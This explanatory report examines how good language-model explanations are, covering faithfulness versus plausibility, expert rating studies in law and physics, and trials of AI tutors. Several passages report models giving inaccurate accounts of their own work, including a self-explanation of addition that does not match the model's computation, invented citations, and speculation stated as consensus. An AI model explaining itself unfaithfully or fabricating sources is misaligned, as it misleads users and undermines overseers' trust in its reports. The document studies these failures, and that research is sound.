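# Explanations written by language models: how good they are, how they can be checked, and the risks of an opaque explainer

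## What makes an explanation good, checkable or faithful?

An explanation is text or dialogue meant to help someone understand why or how something is so. People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to explain tides, tenancy agreements, scan results and mathematical proofs. How good an explanation is depends on its purpose. Readers can learn nothing from a correct explanation and be convinced by a wrong one. When a model explains its own answer, it also matters whether the explanation matches how the model produced that answer.

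### How a language model produces an explanation

A language model is a neural network, in effect a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given the text so far, it computes how likely each word or part of a word is to come next. Software picks one of the likely options, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. This process produces both answers and explanations.

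The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set a model's weights in stages. During pre-training, an algorithm runs the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights wherever the predictions are bad. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer and partly by using tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can recognise a correct answer. Many newer models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, high up until someone grinds it, and dry until someone drowns it. The answer is a coffee bean. A model that answered at once chose a sugar cube and defended the choice line by line, arguing that white sugar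 looks dark once it is in the coffee. A model with a chain of thought considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the bean.

This training does not directly reward accurate reasons. Raters reward text they like, and automatic checks can be limited to the final answer, so a model can score well even when its stated reason played no part in producing the answer.

Nobody can simply look up the model's real reasons, either. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Anyone who has the model's file can see its weights, but according to the philosopher of science Eamon Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, nobody can give an intelligible reading of the formula as a whole. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity, a term that Paul Humphreys introduced for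 computer simulations. A process is opaque when a person cannot know all the factors that bear on whether its results deserve belief. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that an algorithm may also be opaque to only some of its users.

Ordinary users of a chatbot see only its text, while researchers see somewhat more. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its staff needed a few hours to understand the computation behind a prompt of some tens of words, and that their tools captured only a fraction of it. In May 2026 Anthropic published another method, natural language autoencoders, which trains a model to put its own internal activity into words. But a November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still finds that current methods account for only a fraction of model behaviour. Opaque generation is a name for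 this situation, in which users cannot see the reasons behind a text at all and researchers can see them only in part.

### Explaining the world and explaining an answer

A reader can check a model's explanation of why the sky is blue against a physics textbook, without knowing how the model works. But a model's explanation of why it refused a loan is a claim about the model itself. An account of why a model gave a particular answer is called a self-explanation. "The income is too low for the sum requested" may be true of the applicant and a sensible reason to refuse, even if the deciding factor was the applicant's postcode.

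An explanation can be correct about its subject but wrong about how the model reached its answer. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model ran two computations in parallel, one estimating the approximate size of the sum and the other finding its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used. Anthropic suggests this happens because models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but have to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

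*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) says that when a model is asked "why?", its answer is more predicted text, "a domain-level story, not a mechanism-level trace". The paper adds that people are no better off, since nobody has access to the workings of their own brain. That is fair, but we still expect people to explain their decisions. We ask a loan officer which facts about the application decided the matter, and whether different facts would have changed the outcome. The standard for models can be equally modest. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a faithful account to name the causally important factors and to describe correctly how they worked together, but not to list every internal step.

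### Five properties, and the seasons

An explanation is *true* if what it states is correct. It is *understood* if its reader grasps it well enough to draw conclusions from it. It is *plausible* if it convinces the reader, whether or not it deserves to. It is *checkable* if a given reader, with limited time and knowledge, can test whether it is true. Only a self-explanation can be *faithful*, which means that it reflects what actually determined the model's answer.

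Take the question why summers are warm, and a reader in Europe who remembers some school geography and has ten minutes to spare.

| Explanation | True | Understood | Plausible | Checkable by this reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Earth's axis is tilted, which brings the northern half closer to the Sun in June. Being closer makes it warmer. | No | Yes | Yes | With difficulty |
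| The Earth's axis is tilted, so in June the northern half gets steeper sunlight and longer days. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At latitude φ, a day's sunlight is proportional to h₀ sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ sin h₀. | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A reader can reject the first version by recalling that Australians celebrate Christmas in summer. The second is more instructive because it passes that test: if the tilt brings one half of the Earth closer to the Sun, the other half should have the opposite season. A reader who tried only this test would therefore become more confident in a false explanation. The error shows up when the distances are compared. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across and the Sun is 150 million kilometres away, so the tilt can change the distance by less than a hundredth of one per cent.

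Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, accept a passed check as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, however the model replies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the same condition to accounts of a model's internals, arguing that a check can support an explanation only if it could also have refuted it.

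An astronomer might want the formula in the last row and could check it quickly, but to the reader in the example it only looks authoritative. Understanding, plausibility and checkability all depend on the reader as well as the text, which studies easily overlook. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson, while a doctor spots flawed reasoning in the same passage.

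None of the four versions is faithful or unfaithful, because none is about a model. But suppose someone asks a model whether January is a summer month in Melbourne. The model answers "yes" and, when asked how it got there, replies that it worked the answer out from the tilt of the Earth's axis. If the answer really rested on the many sentences in the training text about hot Januaries in Australia, the reply is sound astronomy but an unfaithful self-explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that a wrong answer can also come with a faithful account of how it arose. For example, a model might answer "no" because it applied the northern calendar, and report exactly that.

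### Plausibility is no guide to faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg's short opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) popularised the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. They define plausibility as how convincing an account of a model's decision is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They complained that researchers often measured plausibility but claimed faithfulness. One of their examples is a component trained on human-written explanations to justify each decision. Such training favours plausible justifications but does not guarantee faithful ones.

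In one example, a judge sees a program's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a stated reason. If the judge believes this is the program's real reason, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome, because it can have legal consequences.

From this, Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. People who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. When its output is right, it highlights random content words, and when its output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than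 the punctuation, so they follow the program when it is right and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the program decided. The example also matters for checking explanations, because it shows that a completely unfaithful explanation can still help its users.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness is a matter of degree and that a method should be judged by how faithful it is for particular tasks and inputs. An explanation is an approximation that leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input where it doesn't match the model's computation.

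*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, still sorts the evaluation of explanations under the same two headings. The confusion also persists. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that dealt with chains of thought, and 217 of them based a central claim on the written steps being a true account of a model's computation.

### What the common measures capture

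When experts choose the better of two explanations, their choice shows which one they find more plausible. Because experts are best placed to notice errors, their preferences are a partial guide to truth. But tone and length also affect their choices, and experts are seldom the people who needed the explanation. Ratings by ordinary readers measure little beyond plausibility and satisfaction.

Testing people's understanding requires taking the model away first. If they can still use it, a good score may only mean that they repeated its answers.

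Two figures measure checkability in practice. Agreement with correct answers is the share of cases in which a person accepts the model's answer when it is right. Error recovery is the share of cases in which a person rejects a wrong answer and supplies the right one. If a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, someone who accepts every answer reaches 80 per cent accuracy and perfect agreement with correct answers, but zero error recovery. Researchers call this habit overreliance, and it cannot be detected from accuracy alone.

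Simulatability comes closest to faithfulness. The idea is that a faithful account should let an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the example of a model that judges whether patients have heart disease. An observer, itself another model, sees one patient's details and the verdict, and has to predict the verdict on a second patient who differs only in age. It predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it. If age decides the matter, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

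(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 0.3. A negative score means that the explanations mislead. Prediction is only a proxy for faithfulness, since an explanation may predict behaviour well without describing its cause. Other tests of faithfulness rely on other assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their results can differ between tasks and models.

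### Checkable content, opaque origin

For someone who only has to decide whether to accept an answer, faithfulness may hardly matter. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, illustrate this with a program that reports that a maze has a route from entrance to exit, and draws it. A person can check the line in seconds, and how the program found it is irrelevant. A bad line, however, does not prove that no route exists. Fok and Weld also reviewed 29 results from earlier studies of people deciding with AI advice. In five, explanations clearly raised the human–AI team's performance above that of both the person alone and the AI alone, and all five involved explanations that let people verify the answer. This pattern is only suggestive, because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves to support a theory about them. They also acknowledge that faithful explanations may be useful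 for other purposes, such as finding faults in a program.

Duede reaches a similar view by looking at scientific practice. Mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of knots, the signature, from their geometry. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, which suggested a hidden connection, and further analysis identified the three geometric quantities that mattered most. The mathematicians then framed a conjecture and set about proving a theorem in the usual way. The network had helped them find the conjecture, but its opacity had no bearing on whether the theorem was true. Duede argues that opacity does matter when the output is itself the justification, as when a doctor acts on a diagnosis and the only reason to believe it is that the network produced it.

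Zhang and colleagues call the hoped-for arrangement "verifiability without transparency". It is an open question how much it matters that nobody can check an explanation's origin if a reader can check its content. It matters very little when a model explains the seasons, but it matters completely for the refused loan, because that explanation is a claim about the computation behind the refusal, and the applicant cannot test the stated reason against that computation. Most of what people ask models to explain lies between these two cases, and readers can test some parts of the explanation but have to take the rest on trust.

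## Do experts rate language models' explanations above those of human experts?

Experts in at least one field, law, do prefer language models' explanations. When US law professors compared short answers to students' questions without knowing who had written them, they chose a language model's answer over a colleague's about three-quarters of the time. The evidence on research-level questions is older and more mixed. In one small study, experts tended to prefer explanations that they had rated as less accurate.

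### Sixteen law professors

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited sixteen professors from fourteen law schools, all of whom teach first-year contracts from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers picked 40, with ten each on what a case or statute says, a legal doctrine, how the law applies to invented facts, and the policy behind a rule. In one of the invented cases, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then revokes the offer through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. The question is whether the winner can still claim the prize.

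Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written, and two Google systems answered all 40 questions. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the strongest models when the answers were judged in August 2025. The other was NotebookLM, which runs largely on the same model but looks up passages in documents the user supplies, in this case the casebook. The researchers told both systems to keep to the length of a typical professor's answer, ideally about 90 words.

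The professors then read pairs of unlabelled answers and picked the one in each pair they would rather give to a student. At least one answer in every pair came from a model. The professors could not declare a tie, and they could flag any answer as bad enough to harm learning. Together they made 2,918 comparisons.

The models won 75.3 per cent of their comparisons with professors, and the two systems did about equally well. All sixteen judges favoured the models overall, choosing them at least 56 per cent of the time. Individual professors won between 3 and 51 per cent of their comparisons with the models, so the models were roughly level with the best professor and far ahead of the typical one.

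The harm flags follow a similar pattern. On average, 3.5 per cent of the models' answers were flagged, against 12.1 per cent of the professors' answers. But the rate for individual professors ranged from 1 per cent to almost 40 per cent, so some professors' answers were flagged no more often than the models'.

Gemini won 77.2 per cent of contests on cases and statutes and 74.2 per cent of those on invented facts. The difference is small, even though one might expect a model to be better at reciting cases than at applying the law to new facts. Narrower categories contain too few questions for their results to mean much. For example, only two of the 40 questions contained a false premise, although these might be the hardest for a model that tends to agree with its user.

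### What the professors' votes can show

The sixteen human authors were told to answer as they would in office hours, to write for no more than three minutes, and to avoid research or long thought. Their answers fairly represent what a student gets from a busy professor, but they do not show how well a professor can explain something when given more time. The authors marked 14 of their 153 answers as outside their course or needing research, and leaving those out barely changed the result, so unfamiliar topics do not explain it.

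A forced choice also shows only which answer the rater prefers. Both answers could be excellent, or both could contain the same mistake. No students read the answers, and Salinas and colleagues say they have not shown that students would learn more. Their sixteen volunteers came from a pool of sixty and included a disproportionate number from the most prestigious law schools.

The models may simply write in a way that professors like. To test this, the researchers measured seven surface features of each answer, including its length, reading ease and confidence of tone, and tried to predict the winner of each pair from these features alone. Length was the strongest predictor. By their estimate, if two answers are otherwise alike but one is longer by a standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale), the longer one should win about 65 per cent of the time. Oddly, answers that were easier to read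 were more likely to lose. So were answers with more questions and prompts to guide the student, which educators generally recommend.

These features did not account for the whole advantage. When the researchers sorted the contests into ten groups by the predicted chance of a model winning, the models consistently did better than predicted, by the largest margin where the prediction was lowest. This suggests that the professors were responding partly to content. But the seven features are crude counts of words and punctuation, so the excess could also come from an appealing style that the features don't measure.

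If the professors were responding to quality, they should also tend to agree about which answers deserve to win. Two judges who each picked the model three times in four, independently of each other, would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). When several professors judged the same contest between Gemini and a colleague, they agreed about 77 per cent of the time on policy questions, 68 per cent on cases and statutes, and 65 per cent on the other two types. Salinas and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared professional standard. However, they compare their figures with the lowest possible agreement, which is 50 per cent at this win rate. Compared with the 62.5 per cent expected from independent choices, the evidence for a shared standard looks weak except on policy questions, where it looks good.

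The researchers also used a model, Llama-4 Maverick, as a judge so that they could cover more systems than the professors had time for. On pairs that the professors had already judged, it agreed with the majority about as often as the professor who agreed most often. It then ranked eleven systems, all above the average professor, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. This is weaker evidence than the professors' votes because models used as judges are known to favour long answers, and the researchers had checked this one only on answers from the professors and the two Google systems.

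Several earlier studies of legal AI reached much less favourable conclusions. Salinas and colleagues attribute the difference partly to method, since other researchers often graded answers against a fixed solution instead of asking experts which of two answers they preferred. Salinas and colleagues also used newer models that reason before answering. Both explanations are plausible, and the difference in method matters because experts can prefer a model's answer even when it contains errors that a marking scheme would catch. A comparison of model and expert rationales for the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, bears more directly on whether readers notice such errors.

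### Research questions

In *Expert evaluation of LLM world models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on a subject much less settled than first-year contract law. Certain copper-based materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists have studied them since 1986 but still don't agree on how they work. Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions about these materials. Nine of the specialists graded the text of the systems' answers without knowing which system had produced which answer. They rated each answer's balance, completeness, brevity and evidence as bad, acceptable or good.

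This study measures the systems against what the panel thought a good answer should contain. It has no win rate against human experts because none wrote competing answers.

The panel found the systems surprisingly competent. All six did well on questions with a definite numerical answer, such as the chemical composition at which one material's electronic structure changes. They had more trouble connecting different kinds of experiment. One question was about the evidence for a leading idea, that a phase transition at absolute zero (a "quantum critical point") shapes how the materials behave. The panel listed ten lines of evidence, and even the best answers covered only a few. Two of the systems could search a library of 1,726 experimental papers that the researchers had assembled, but they still missed relevant papers in it that did not explicitly mention quantum critical points.

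Other answers cited early experiments on how electrons pair up in some of the materials and left out later work, also in the library, that had revised the conclusion. The systems sometimes attached irrelevant references to reasonable statements or presented speculation as consensus. None could take information directly from a published graph. Guo and colleagues warn that even subtle inaccuracies can mislead people outside the field, because the tone was authoritative throughout. They judged the systems unsuitable for serious scholarly use without expert oversight.

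That judgement concerns products from December 2024, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and models have improved greatly since then. While the paper was in preparation, several panel members noticed that newer versions handled text better, although their use of graphs still seemed poor. The list of faults remains useful because a non-specialist would have missed most of them. Such a reader can't tell from the answer alone that it leaves out six lines of evidence or cites an experiment that a later one overturned.

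The two studies also differ on whether giving a model the right documents improves its explanations. In superconductivity, NotebookLM with the specialists' library beat the systems that searched the open web on balance, completeness and evidence. In contract law, NotebookLM with the casebook won only about 40 per cent of its contests with plain Gemini, and did hardly any better on questions that the casebook answers. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini had already learned first-year contract law, so long extracts added little except distraction. The curated library may have helped in superconductivity because the physics literature is more scattered and about half of the experimental papers were not freely available online.

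Scientists have also compared a model's longer answers with human ones. OpenScholar is an open-source system that answers research questions from a collection of 45 million papers. Its developers, at the University of Washington and the research institute Ai2, published their evaluation in *Nature* in February 2026. Sixteen scientists preferred its answers to those of subject experts 51 per cent of the time, according to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). They preferred a second version's answers to the experts' 70 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT's 31 per cent of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026).

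Length is a bigger problem here than in the law study. Answers from the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447 words, while those from the human authors averaged 424. The developers credit the system's success mainly to the breadth and depth of its answers, and longer answers have more room for both. The human authors were doctoral students and postdocs, not leading figures in their fields. OpenScholar's developers also built the test.

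OpenScholar's clearest advantage over other models was in its references. When the researchers asked models that had no collection of papers to search to cite recent literature, the models made up 78 to 98 per cent of the titles they gave. The researchers found no invented references in OpenScholar's answers on computer science or biomedicine, and it cited sources as accurately as the human experts did. This matters to non-expert readers, who can at least check that a cited paper exists. The developers still say that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

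### Experts and lay readers disagree about accuracy

The judges in these studies were all specialists, but most people who ask a model for an explanation are not. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues showed the same explanations to nine AI experts and eleven lay people. The participants read conversations about a program that had either decided on a loan or estimated someone's risk of diabetes. In each conversation, a user asked about the program's output and got two alternative replies, one from a fixed template and one from an OpenAI language model. The participants scored each reply from 1 to 5. The language model was explaining the program rather than itself, using information the researchers had given it, so participants could compare its reply with that information.

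| Average score | Experts: template | Experts: model | Lay readers: template | Lay readers: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Experts and lay readers both found the model's replies more coherent, plausible and useful. Experts scored the model well below the template on accuracy, while lay readers scored it slightly higher. The lay readers' difference is small enough to be chance (p = 0.42), so it is safer to assume they saw no difference in accuracy.

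The experts' complaints were mostly about replies that explained how much each fact about a person had contributed to the program's output. For these replies, they rated the templates 4.55 for accuracy and the language model 2.35. The information came from a bar chart that the designers had flipped so that positive bars meant a good outcome. The model had instructions about this but sometimes interpreted the bars the usual way and got the direction wrong. When it rephrased a written passage of background knowledge, experts rated it as highly as the template.

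This study is small, and its accuracy scores are unreliable. Even among the three most consistent raters in each group, agreement about accuracy was only 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for lay readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The templates were also stiff and sometimes technical, which made the model's prose look better by comparison.

Even so, the experts' scores are relevant to the law professors' judgements. The experts rated the model's replies as more plausible but less accurate than the templates, and Feustel and colleagues report that the experts still preferred the model's replies more often. Expertise helped them see the errors, but accuracy did not decide their choice. The law professors were asked for a single overall judgement, with instructions that mentioned accuracy, clarity and usefulness to students. A professor could flag an answer as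 harmful and still choose it, so the harm flags are a useful supplement to the win rates.

### Experts know more than they can say

A model might explain some things better than a specialist because some of what specialists know is tacit, meaning they cannot put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced teacher, for example, may sense how to respond to a confused child without being able to state a rule.

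In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could recover more by studying what experts do. They used transcripts of online maths lessons for children in the first five years of US schooling. In one, a novice tutor said Mike had four cookies and ate three, and the child answered that ten were left. The tutor called this a good try and awarded a point. An expert who read the transcript suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

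In earlier research, interviews with four expert tutors produced a three-step guide: work out the type of error, choose a strategy from a list, and identify the purpose of that strategy. Cho and colleagues gave 320 transcripts with novice and expert replies to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. Its guide had eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and inviting another attempt.

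The researchers then recruited people with no experience of maths tutoring, gave them different guides, and asked each to reply to five children's mistakes. The analysis covers 456 participants. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The gap in the table is the expert's average score minus the novice's for the same mistake.

| Guide given to the novices | Gap to experts, in points |
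|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Model's steps, written without transcripts | 0.48 |
| Model's steps from transcripts, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Model's steps from transcripts, any number | −0.09 |

The gap was 0.52 points smaller with the model's unrestricted guide than with the experts' own guide, a statistically significant difference. The novices' average was about the same as the experts', but the margin of error is wide enough that the novices could have been somewhat worse.

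It is less clear that the model had uncovered hidden expertise. About four-fifths of the improvement was in caring. On usefulness, novices with the model's guide did not do significantly better than those with the experts' guide. The second step in the model's guide is to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which anyone can do by writing "Good try!". In the experts' guide, encouragement is one of many options. When the model had to condense what it learned from the same transcripts into three steps, its advantage disappeared. A concrete checklist may be easier to follow than an abstract scheme, regardless of who writes it.

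In a related experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using various guides. The guide from the transcripts beat the experts' guide by 0.25 points, but general teaching tips from two American colleges' websites did about as well overall as the guide from the transcripts. The tips scored 0.4 and 0.6 points lower on usefulness but higher on other measures. The model therefore seems to have learned something specific about teaching maths from the transcripts, but less than the headline result suggests.

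GPT-4o also wrote the guides, so it may have given higher scores to replies that followed its own advice. Cho and colleagues checked its scores against those of eight experienced tutors on a sample of 40 replies. The rankings matched fairly well for caring (a correlation of 0.79) and less well for usefulness (0.54). Grok, a model from another company, produced similar results when it scored the replies. No child saw the replies, so the study measures how good they look but not whether they help anyone learn arithmetic.

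Polanyi's point can also count against models. The superconductivity specialists saw connections between experiments that the papers did not state, and the AI systems, which worked from the papers' wording, missed them. The tutors' unspoken knowledge was easier to recover because the transcripts recorded how the tutors used it in each reply, while a finished physics paper records much less of how its authors think.

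## Do people learn as much from a language model as from a human teacher?

People who spent an hour preparing for an exam with a language model improved their test scores almost as much as people who spent it with an experienced human tutor. Over a school term in ten UK schools, neither kind of tutor raised pupils' scores on a general maths test. In several studies, people who could ask a model for whatever they wanted while they practised knew less afterwards than people who practised without one.

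### What an unaided test measures

Suppose a pupil has to factorise x² + 5x + 6 and asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot explains that she needs two numbers that add up to 5 and multiply to 6, and gives the answer, (x + 2)(x + 3). She can copy this answer and get her homework right without reading the explanation. To find out whether she learned anything, her teacher has to ask her to factorise a similar expression, such as x² + 7x + 12, without the chatbot.

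Even a test taken without help can exaggerate how much a student learned. She only needs to remember the answer if the test repeats a question she has just discussed, and a test given five minutes later can't show whether she will remember the method in the long run. New questions after several weeks would be better evidence, but few trials have used them.

Learners' own impressions are a poor substitute for test scores. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored higher on a test than students who had studied without it, but rated their own knowledge no higher. Those who had studied without ChatGPT guessed that it would have added 25.5 percentage points to their score a week later, but the actual difference was 3.9 points.

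### An hour of exam preparation

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly with human tutors. The company Handshake AI funded the trial and ran it in the summer of 2026 with 2,383 people, most aged 18 to 24.

Participants took a 27-question test modelled on either the maths or the verbal (reading and vocabulary) section of the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. They then spent an hour in a text chat with one of 13 AI tutors, in a video call with a human tutor, or watching educational videos on unrelated subjects. Afterwards they took a second test with 27 new questions. About half the participants took the two tests in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the tests would not be mistaken for learning. The tutors knew which questions a participant had got wrong in the first test, but did not see the second.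 The human tutors had either written GRE questions professionally or taught GRE preparation for at least five years.

Compared with the unrelated videos, an hour with a model added 6.2 percentage points to participants' gains, and an hour with a human tutor added 7.0. Each difference amounts to between one and a half and two more correct answers out of 27.

The two figures are close, but that does not show that the tutors are equally good. An ordinary significance test can't show it either, because it can miss a real difference, especially in a small study. For example, UMass Amherst reports no measurable difference in exam scores between an economics class of 29 students who were free to use AI and a class of 28 who were not. With so few students, the study could have missed a sizeable benefit or harm.

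An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the model and the human tutor differ by more than a chosen margin, the largest difference the researchers are willing to ignore. Researchers then test separately whether the model is worse than the tutor by more than the margin and whether it is better by more than the margin. They call the two equivalent only if the data rule out both. With the usual 5 per cent error rate for each test, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Northcutt and colleagues set the margin at a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's results vary.

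| GRE section | Model minus human, in points | 90% interval | Margin | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | −0.58 | −2.18 to 1.03 | ±4.09 | Yes |
| Quantitative | 0.88 | −1.80 to 3.56 | ±4.14 | Yes |
| Verbal | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | ±3.89 | Not established |

In the verbal section, the interval extends beyond the margin and lies entirely below zero, so the human tutors were probably somewhat better there.

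The margin is so wide that, if human tutoring adds about 7 points, a model could provide less than half of that benefit and still count as equivalent. The interval for both sections together is more informative, because it suggests that the models provided at least about two thirds of the benefit.

The evidence on human tutors is also limited, coming from only 140 of the 2,469 sessions and nine tutors in each section. Students who share a tutor do not provide independent evidence, because one excellent tutor can raise all their scores. The main analysis accounts for this. But Northcutt and colleagues could not establish equivalence in either section using a simpler analysis that also grouped students by tutor and left out their starting scores. The combined result still held when they excluded students who had taken both sections.

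No group in the trial spent the hour on practice questions alone, so some of the gains may come from practice that needs no tutor. The researchers also dropped 186 sessions in which participants had barely engaged with the AI tutor. The trial therefore measures what people learn when they use a model and are paid $50 to do so, not how many would choose to use one.

The paper also reports a separate study in which 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans by the different models. Their preferences clearly separated most of the models, but the researchers detected no differences in how much students learned from them. With roughly 160 sessions per model, modest differences could still exist, but expert preference was evidently not a good guide to learning. This bears on the law professors' preference for models' answers over their colleagues'. The cheapest model, Gemma 4 31B, passed an equivalence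 test against the human tutors when tested individually. It cost about 7 cents per session to run, while a human tutor charges around $75 an hour.

### Tutoring in schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a 2025 trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. It took place on Eedi's maths platform for schools, which offers help when a pupil gets a question wrong. After a mistake, some pupils got a written hint, and the others got a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. Human tutors checked every message that LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it.

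| Share of correct answers | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The two rows show that human tutors' lead over the written hint depended heavily on the test. Tutors led by 26 points on the question pupils had just discussed, but by less than 5 on the next topic.

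Pupils taught by the supervised model did best on the next topic, but their lead of 5.5 points over pupils taught by human tutors is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The result also reflects the work of the supervising tutors, who approved about three-quarters of the model's drafts unchanged. Of the changes they made, 44 per cent adjusted the pace, often because a pupil was losing patience with the model's questions. They found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, so the model mainly needed help judging when to stop asking questions.

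The second trial ran from April to July 2026. Eedi explained in *Launched* that it wanted to know whether the gains would show up on a standardised test, and whether a model would teach better if it knew more about each pupil. The company chose Star Maths, a general test that adapts its questions to the pupil. In *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, Brazão (2026) had registered the change in pupils' Star Maths scores as the primary outcome.

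*5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (The 74, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,179 pupils in ten schools used a learning platform for one lesson a week. Pupils did about equally well with human and AI tutors, correctly answering 56 to 58 per cent of similar follow-up questions, compared with 43 per cent for pupils who got the platform's standard help. Giving the model a summary of the pupil's past mistakes made little difference, perhaps because it already had information about the misconception behind each wrong answer.

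But tutoring did not raise scores on Star Maths. Among the 916 pupils who took the test before and after, those with an AI tutor scored about the same as those without a tutor, and those with a human tutor scored slightly lower. The researchers suspect that tutored pupils covered less material in more depth. The ten weekly lessons also totalled only about five hours, and pupils spent only part of that time in conversation. A general test may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect of so little teaching. Even so, because the human tutors had roughly no effect on scores, the AI tutor's similar result does not show that it can replace good teaching.

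Tentative evidence also suggested that tutoring of either kind helped girls slightly and held boys back. The 74 reports that a further trial with more than 15,000 pupils began in September, in which the model talks to pupils directly and humans step in only if a conversation goes wrong. This trial will be a much better test of a model on its own.

Models can also help human tutors explain. In a 2024 trial at Stanford with about 1,000 primary-school pupils, some tutors could choose from three replies that a model suggested. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and up to 9 points more likely if the tutor was inexperienced or had low ratings, according to Stanford's *Research Notes*.

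Schools also have to get pupils to use an AI tutor, since even the best explanation can't help a child who never opens the program. A classroom teacher has an obvious advantage here. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, followed young children in two American school districts who had scheduled time with an AI reading tutor. Of the children left to use it independently, 39 per cent in one district and 47 per cent in the other never did. Children in this group used it for an average of two to five minutes a week, although its provider recommended thirty. Children who used it alongside a human helper spent slightly longer on it, but their reading did not improve measurably.

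### The physics class

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports that students in a college physics course learned more from a structured AI tutor than from a class in which they worked through problems together. Because the study compared the tutor only with this kind of class, the result may not apply to other forms of human teaching.

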